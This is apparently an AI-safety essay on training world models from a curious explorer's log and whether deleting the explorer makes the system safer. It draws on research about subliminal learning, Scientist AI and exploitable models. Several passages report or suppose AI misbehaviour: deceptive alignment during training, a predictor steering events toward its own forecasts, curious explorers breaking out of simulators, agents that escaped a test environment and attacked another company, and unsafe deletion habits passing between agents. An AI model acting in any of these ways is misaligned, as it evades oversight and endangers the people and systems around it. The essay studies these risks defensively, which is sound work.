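−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

A model that predicts 0.7, perhaps to discourage the user from going that way, has an average loss of 0.441. With enough data, training pushes the prediction back toward 0.9, whatever caused the error.

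Training on an existing log also does not reward a model for influencing events. The next observation in the log is the same whatever the model predicts, so a prediction cannot make the future easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions do change what happens next, and training reinforces the actions that lead to higher reward.

Two common variations weaken this argument. When exploration and training alternate, the model's uncertainty affects where the explorer goes and therefore what data it collects. A model could in principle have a lower loss over a whole run if its uncertainty estimates steered the explorer toward places that are easy to predict. Ordinary gradient descent does not reward such steering, because each update uses only the data already collected. But designers who compare many complete runs and keep the model with the lowest loss on its own log would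 select for it.

The other variation trains the model by reinforcement learning on its own generated sequences. Li and colleagues did this to remove visible defects from predicted robot videos. If the reward covers a whole video, training can favour early frames that make later frames easier to draw, such as a gripper that stops before a difficult contact. This is still far from giving the model a goal about the world, but it does reward outputs for their effects on later outputs, which supervised training on a log does not.

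The loss also doesn't measure how the model behaves in situations outside the log. A model could contain an objective that affects its predictions only in rare circumstances absent from the log, and training would not detect it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more troubling case, deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser performs well during training so that training won't change its objective. This requires the network to represent that it is in training. Camera images of a simulated building contain no information about neural networks or training, so a model that learned only from them has little basis for such a representation, whereas a language model's training data includes a great deal of text about both.

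The nearest direct evidence comes from networks that choose moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess program Leela's network, which learns to predict the moves that a separate tree search selects. In a chosen set of positions, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found internal plans in an agent trained to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They could change what the agent did by editing those plans.

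These results make internal planning a realistic possibility for a model that has to predict a planner's actions, including the explorer's. They do not show internal planning in a model that predicts only observations. Neither network had a goal different from the one its training rewarded, and there appears to be no direct evidence of a mesa-optimiser with its own goal in a world model.

Designers can make an internal planner or goal less likely by training only on a fixed log, leaving planners out of the data, and limiting the computation between input and prediction. With language-model predictors, that computation is often not limited. *How To Train Your World Model* prompts the model to reason step by step about the mechanics before it predicts, which gives it room for long chains of reasoning. The written steps make part of the reasoning readable, but they may not reflect everything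 that determines the answer.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's output that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who named the effect, instructed a language model, for example, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number, then trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the owl more often than before.

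One explanation is that the associations inside a network overlap. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews a finding that raising the probability of the word "owl" in one model also raises the probability of "087". A teacher that likes owls would then write slightly different numbers, and a student that learns to imitate them would become more likely to favour owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the trait as a fixed direction added to the model's activations. Traits that researchers could not induce this way, such as a preference for raccoons, did not transfer. The directions also worked less reliably in other models, which would explain why transfer is strongest between copies of one model.

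Skills, like preferences, can transfer from one model to another. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to reproduce the outputs of a small random network, then trained a student model with the same base on unrelated text from the teacher. The student's answers explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's.

#### The role of a shared starting point

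Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical account based on shared starting weights. A simplified version is short. Let the shared weights be w₀ and let the teacher's trait change them by a small amount Δ. For any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the untrained student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. A gradient step that trains the student to match the teacher, with squared error and step size η, changes the student's weights by

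η Σ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

The dot product of this change with Δ is η Σ ‖J(x)Δ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. The calculation doesn't guarantee this if the two models start from different weights.

Later experiments show that a shared start helps a great deal but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They used small language models with known starting weights and a known order of training data, and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

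| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal. When the student instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. Using different models for the explorer and the predictor therefore reduces the risk in some settings but does not remove it.

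Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. They found that transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as its training examples, and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights, so LoRA is not essential. But they used much smaller models, and their strongest results between different models often came from long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

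#### An agent's habits

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an agent's habits spread in the same way, which makes their study the closest to the case of training on an explorer's log. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks such as listing files. They used a program to discard every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete" or "purge", and trained a student on the rest.

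They tested the student on ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a milder action. They also trained two control students on plans from different teachers. One teacher had learned random harmless tasks, and the other had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions.

| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, after it could investigate | Episodes that ended in destruction |
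|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The control students' results show that part of the effect in the first column has nothing to do with deletion. The training plans were short and committed to an action at once, so students trained on them did the same. Once the agents could look before acting, the controls returned almost to the original model's rate of destructive first choices, while the deleting teacher's student did not. The size of the effect is uncertain, since three training runs gave plan-only rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The effect also appeared, though less clearly, in a student from another model family, which chose destructive actions first 25.5% of the time, against 16.2%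 for its original model. One of that student's three runs fell below the original model's rate.

Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit, but one candidate is the selection of tasks. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, so the habit influenced which tasks remained. If this selection contributed, checking plans one at a time could not reveal it. An explorer's log is also selected, because the explorer's choices determine which situations occur. But in larger models the filter removed few plans and the habit still spread, so heavy selection can't be the whole explanation.

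#### Why predicting a simulator is different

In all these experiments, the student learned to reproduce something the teacher produced. A world model that predicts only observations learns to reproduce the simulator's output. If y(x) is what the simulator returned for history and action x, and f(x, w₀) is the model's prediction before training, the gradient step becomes

η Σ J(x)ᵀ (y(x) − f(x, w₀))

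The explorer's weight change, Δ, does not appear, so the argument that a student moves toward its teacher does not apply. This is an inference from the theory, and no experiment has tested it.

The explorer still determines which values of x occur, and frequencies alone can carry a preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In their smallest models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% in a second family of models. However, the student was still learning to produce those numbers. In a world model, the frequencies of the explorer's actions affect only the inputs and how much weight each situation gets. They could distort a model of the wrong form, as earlier sections showed, but there is no known way for them to pass on an unrelated preference.

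Most of this evidence comes from language models, so we can infer little from it about world models that learn from video. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes the earlier literature as limited to language models, although Tang and colleagues also cite work on small toy networks.

### One language model in both roles

The risk is greatest when the explorer and the world model come from the same language model, as they apparently do in *How To Train Your World Model*, because subliminal transfer is strongest between models with the same starting point. The explorer also gets its trait from an instruction, as the teachers did in those experiments. The obstacle to transfer is that the loss covers only the environment's replies. If designers included the explorer's actions in the loss, they would recreate the experiment of Dang and colleagues without the filter.

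Even the correct loss may not be enough when the environment is partly a language model. In the negotiation game, the world model learns to predict replies written by another language model. If that partner and the world model came from the same base model, the partner's traits could spread to the world model through text that never mentions them. Deleting the explorer would not remove these traits, because they would come from the partner.

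A language model also has abilities from its earlier training. The models in *How To Train Your World Model* could already follow instructions and propose plans before training on any logs. Fine-tuning one of them to predict observations doesn't necessarily remove those abilities, so a user who asks it for the best next action instead of a prediction may get a competent answer. In that case, no planner has to form during fine-tuning, because the model could already plan.

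*How To Train Your World Model* reports no test of whether the fine-tuned models acquired the explorer's traits. Nobody appears to have tested this for any world model that shares a base model with its explorer. Designers who want to avoid the question can train a predictor from random weights on observations alone, in a simulator without language models, but they would give up the general knowledge that makes language models attractive as world models.

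## Does discarding the explorer make the whole system safer?

Discarding the explorer makes the deployed system safer in one respect, because the policy that pursued a goal can no longer act. It does nothing about the risks while the explorer is running, and it does not stop anyone from building a new agent around the retained model. The safety argument for the design has four premises:

1. AI systems are dangerous mainly when they act in pursuit of goals.
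2. The explorer pursued a goal, but it acted only in a simulator.
3. The designers have deleted the explorer.
4. The retained model only predicts.

The most detailed argument of this kind is the case for Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators hope to build. Scientist AI has no explorer, so the case for it supports the claims about goals and prediction but not the claim that a goal-directed explorer is harmless if it stays in a simulator and is deleted afterwards.

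### Danger without a goal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. They claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such escapes. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and produce only probabilities. One part would propose causal theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

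The explore-and-discard design fits this scheme well. The explorer in the six-room building had knowledge, four possible moves and a goal, such as finding places where its predictors disagreed. The retained model has only the knowledge.

But loss of control is only one kind of danger, and deleting the explorer doesn't prevent misuse or prediction errors. Bengio and colleagues note that people could misuse Scientist AI to design weapons or write propaganda. The retained model can also be wrong, and gaps or confounding in the explorer's log make some errors more likely. If the model gives a 99% chance that a jammed fire exit will open, someone who relies on that prediction could get hurt, even though nothing in the system pursued a goal.

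### While the explorer is running

Deleting the explorer afterwards does not make data collection any safer. While the explorer is running, safety depends on how well the simulator isolates it and on what it can do. A policy that can only choose one of four moves in a simulated building has almost no means of affecting anything else, however capable the network is. A language model that explores by writing shell commands has many more. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes agents that got out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. The evaluation organisation METR published its own investigation of the same agents that month. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, not gathering data for a world model, but an explorer with similar abilities would need similar containment.

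Curiosity could make containment harder. Whatever lies outside the simulator is unfamiliar to the model, so an explorer rewarded for surprise or disagreement would earn a large reward for reaching it, if any of its actions led there. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related problem in designing real experiments, where a system that seeks information might tamper with the sources it learns from. They suggest excluding such tampering from the experiment's scope. They also don't assume that a simulator makes an agent safe, and they explain why Scientist AI should not behave like a reinforcement-learning agent trained in one.

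Deleting the explorer does remove the later risk of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent behaves well throughout training because its learned goal happens to match the intended one there, then behaves differently in new circumstances. A deleted explorer never meets those circumstances, but the risk remains if copies of its weights survive or someone uses the log to train an imitation. Deletion also cannot undo anything the explorer has already done outside the simulator.

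### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The absence of a policy network is not enough to establish the remaining premise, that the retained model only predicts, because a predictor could in principle choose its predictions for their effects. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit that develops the system, gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then makes the prediction come true by playing badly on purpose.

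*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this through "consequence-invariant" training, in which no part of the process may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people receive its answers. This rules out choosing the saved version of a network that made the fewest errors after release, because a version could reduce its errors by making events more predictable. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects cannot change its training.

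They also express the idea as a symmetry, which says roughly that if the past and the prior give no reason to expect one future more than another, swapping those futures should not change how training proceeds. In their example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. Publishing a forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes that the true probability. All these forecasts are accurate, so requiring accuracy would not stop a predictor from steering the marker to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below +5 and 25% whenever it is above.

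A predictor with the symmetry could not do this. If b(z) is the amount by which its forecast for a step to the right exceeds 50% when the marker is at z, then

b(−z) = −b(z)

Under the symmetry requirement, a predictor that pushes the marker right from +3 would have to push it left from −3, away from +5. It could still steer toward 0, because that target is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this limit and add that the requirement is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour. They impose it on the training process rather than on every intermediate predictor, since a half-trained network will break the symmetry through ordinary mistakes.

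Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones at any level of training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because the harms it considers require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those harms. The safety case depends on these two arguments, which are much less formal than the inequality.

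Training the retained model on a finished log already follows the basic rule, since it does not reward predictions for their effects. Removing failed attempts from the log could still introduce a preference, because it gives extra weight to success. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar case in their 2025 proposal, where they say that a classifier has a preference if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another.

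Other parts of the safety case for Scientist AI don't apply to a retained world model. Scientist AI would average over all plausible explanations of its data, whereas ordinary training can produce a model that settles on one explanation and is confident even where the log contains little data. Scientist AI would also start from untrained weights. A retained model that began as a language model has already learned to imitate people, which is one of the sources of hidden goals that Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

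#### What Scientist AI's advocates say about experiments

Neither paper proposes discarding an agent and training a predictor on its log. In the 2025 plan, a network proposes experiments, and people carry them out or simulate them. The network learns to suggest experiments in proportion to their expected information gain, which is how much they should reveal about competing theories. An ideal curious explorer would seek the same thing. To train the network, the system repeatedly samples a candidate experiment, a theory and an outcome that the theory predicts, then calculates how informative that outcome would be.

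Suppose two theories about the corridor lamp are equally likely: either the switch lights it 90% of the time, or a timer controls it and the switch does nothing. Pressing the switch at an hour when the timer would leave the lamp off would yield 0.76 bits of information on average. Pressing it just as the timer is due to turn the lamp on would yield only 0.05 bits, because both theories predict light. A program can calculate both values without pressing the switch. Bengio and colleagues present the method as a way to do science without reinforcement-learning agents, so their plan replaces the explorer instead of discarding it.

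The 2026 safety case assumes a fixed dataset. Later observations, including the results of the predictor's own answers, can be used only in a later training run, as part of a larger dataset. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has selected the data so that accurate answers based on it would lead to harm. They think such selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they don't analyze deliberate attempts.

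A curious explorer in a simulated building is highly selective about the data it collects, but it has no reason to choose data based on what would happen when the world model is released, because it knows nothing about that model. An explorer that understood what its log was for might have such a reason, which is another argument for using simple explorers rather than language models. The usual practice of alternating between exploration and training also means that the dataset isn't fixed during training. Designers can largely fix this by training a new network from scratch on the finished log.

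### Turning the predictor into an agent

A short program can make the retained model part of an agent again without changing the model's weights. In the building, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten moves. The program can use the model to predict where each sequence leads, pick the one most likely to open the storeroom, and carry it out. Such models are usually meant to help choose actions, and Sekar and colleagues trained new task policies inside theirs after discarding the explorer.

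The difference between rating moves and making them is small. A program that displays the probability of success for each possible move is a classifier. To turn it into a player, a programmer adds one instruction,

a* = argmaxₐ P(success | h, a)

and permission to execute the result. "It only predicts" therefore describes how people use the model, which can change after the designers release it.

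Sometimes a person can get a plan from the world model just by asking it a question. If someone asks which action will open the storeroom, an accurate answer is a plan that a person can carry out, even though the model can't act. Even a model that takes actions as inputs and never outputs them can provide this answer if someone compares its predictions for each action, without a copy of the explorer's policy.

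Bengio and his coauthors accept the objection. They warn in their 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even inadvertently, by repeatedly asking it what to do next, acting on the answers and feeding back the results. The 2026 guarantee covers harmful tendencies that arise inside the predictor but excludes agents that people build on top of it.

One reply is that a deliberately added planner is easier to control than a goal hidden in a network. Its programmers write down the goal, decide how far ahead it searches and can switch it off. LawZero wants to put any agency that a system needs in explicit code that people can audit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing a software patch while a separate predictor forecasts the consequences. This is a good reason to prefer explicit planners to hidden goals, but such planners offer less protection against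 people who openly write a bad goal.

Another reply is to check each answer before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance. It then estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this number would lead to harm, and compares that with the risk of saying nothing. The system withholds the answer. This check works only while users have to go through it, and someone with a copy of the weights can run the predictor without it.

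The retained model could not perform this check. Its log covers rooms, keys and lamps but not users or what they might do with an answer, so the designers would need a second, much more knowledgeable system to act as the guard. But a model of six rooms would be little use to a dangerous planner, and anyone who has the original simulator can search for plans in that instead. The objection is most serious for models that cover much of the real world, which are also the models people would most want to build.

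### Searching for the model's mistakes

Adding a planner makes the model's errors more harmful. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true success rate of 50%, and the model wrongly predicts a 95% success rate for a random 1% of them. A person who asks about a single plan gets a misleading answer 1% of the time. A program that picks the plan with the highest prediction out of ten picks an overrated one about 10% of the time, and a program that picks from all 1,000 almost always does.

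*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some misranking of this kind is nearly unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable for a given task if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

J is the expected total reward in the real environment and Ĵ is the model's estimate of it, so the model ranks the worse policy higher. Such a pair exists whenever the available policies include every small variation on some policy, unless the model ranks all of them correctly or, trivially, all of them earn the same reward in the environment or in the model. Considering only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this. With a finite list of policies, some models may avoid this, but the paper found no general condition that guarantees it.

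The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the mistake will have serious consequences. According to the paper, small, rare reversals should be harmless in practice. The paper also covers only environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe fully, so it excludes a building seen through a camera.

A second theorem deals with the size of the mistake. Let δ be the model's largest error for any situation and action, as a total variation distance, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. The model and the environment cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each if the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

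H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

When ε is 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with a worst error of 0.01 is safe in this sense for 11 steps, and one with a worst error of 0.0001 is safe for 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

Because δ is the worst error anywhere, one unexplored room can determine it. If the explorer never opened the storeroom and the model is completely wrong about what happens there, δ is 1 and the guaranteed horizon is two steps. Good exploration therefore makes later planning safer, which favors a capable explorer, although the risks during data collection favor a simple one.

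Bengio and colleagues (2025) call plans that look good only inside a model "false treasures" and attribute them to overconfidence. Averaging over several explanations of the data helps. If one of five equally plausible models gives a plan a 95% chance of success and the other four give it the correct 50%, the average is 59%. The planner still overrates the plan, but it would now choose an alternative whose true and predicted chances are both 60%. An earlier method, MOReL, makes uncertain transitions lead to a dead end in the planner's model, so the planner avoids them. Both approaches need a measure of uncertainty, which is a reason to keep the ensemble that Plan2Explore discards.

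### When the model goes out of date

A frozen model describes the environment as it was when the log ended. This hardly matters for a game whose rules never change. But if the simulated building represents a real one, its owners will eventually move the key or rewire the corridor switch. The model may account for the moved key once a camera image shows it, but it will keep making the old predictions about the switch at least until someone presses it.

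If learning what the switch does requires action, so does learning what it does after the rewiring, and the designers will want an explorer again. This is a difficulty for the safety argument, because they can reuse the old explorer only if they never discarded it, and training a new one repeats the risks of collection. Suppose each collection run has an independent 1% chance of a serious incident. With one run a month, the chance of at least one incident in five years is about 45%. Better isolation would lower that chance, but deleting each explorer after its run would not.

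An explorer in a simulator also cannot discover that the real switch has changed until someone examines the real building and updates the simulator. The explorer extracts knowledge that the simulator already contains and puts it in a form that a network can learn from. The people who build and correct the simulator take the actions that reveal cause and effect in the real world.

Designers could instead update the model with observations from everyday use, which would fit the larger datasets that Bengio and colleagues allow for later training runs. Those observations would depend on the model's earlier predictions. If it wrongly predicts that an exit is locked, people will stop trying the door, and the new data won't show the mistake. People would still need to run some deliberate tests, though perhaps few enough to do by hand.

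### Other ways to collect the data

Designers who don't want a goal-directed explorer at any stage can use passive records, human-run experiments or random actions. Each gives up something different.

| Source of data | What acts during collection | What the designers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Passive records | Nothing new | Evidence about actions nobody took, and often the means to tell causes from correlations |
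| Human-run experiments | People, or scripts they write | Speed and volume |
| Random actions | A random-number generator | Situations that take many correct moves to reach |
| A curious explorer, deleted afterwards | A goal-directed policy | Safety that doesn't depend on containment |

Passive records can include other people's experiments. The data for Scientist AI would contain medical studies and replicated measurements as well as ordinary text, so the predictor could learn from interventions without making any. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as the dataset grows, it will reveal as much about the true causal structure as observable facts can. This assumption is strong for a new environment, where nobody has run the relevant experiments.

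How much time human-run experiments take depends on what people have to approve. At five seconds per action, approving every step of a 100,000-step run, the length of one curious round in *GameBoyWorlds*, would take 139 hours. Approving a script that presses the corridor switch 50 times at odd hours takes a minute. Scripts work well when people know which question they want to answer, but a curious explorer is more useful when they don't, because it can find a mechanism nobody thought to test.

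Random actions avoid both goals and confounding, but a random walker seldom gets far. A simulator partly solves this problem because its designers can start an episode anywhere. They could place the random walker inside the storeroom, or at its door with the key in hand, and record what follows. The model would then have data on the storeroom without any policy having learned to reach it. But the designers would have to choose the starting points, so the log would still lack data on anything they didn't know to look for.
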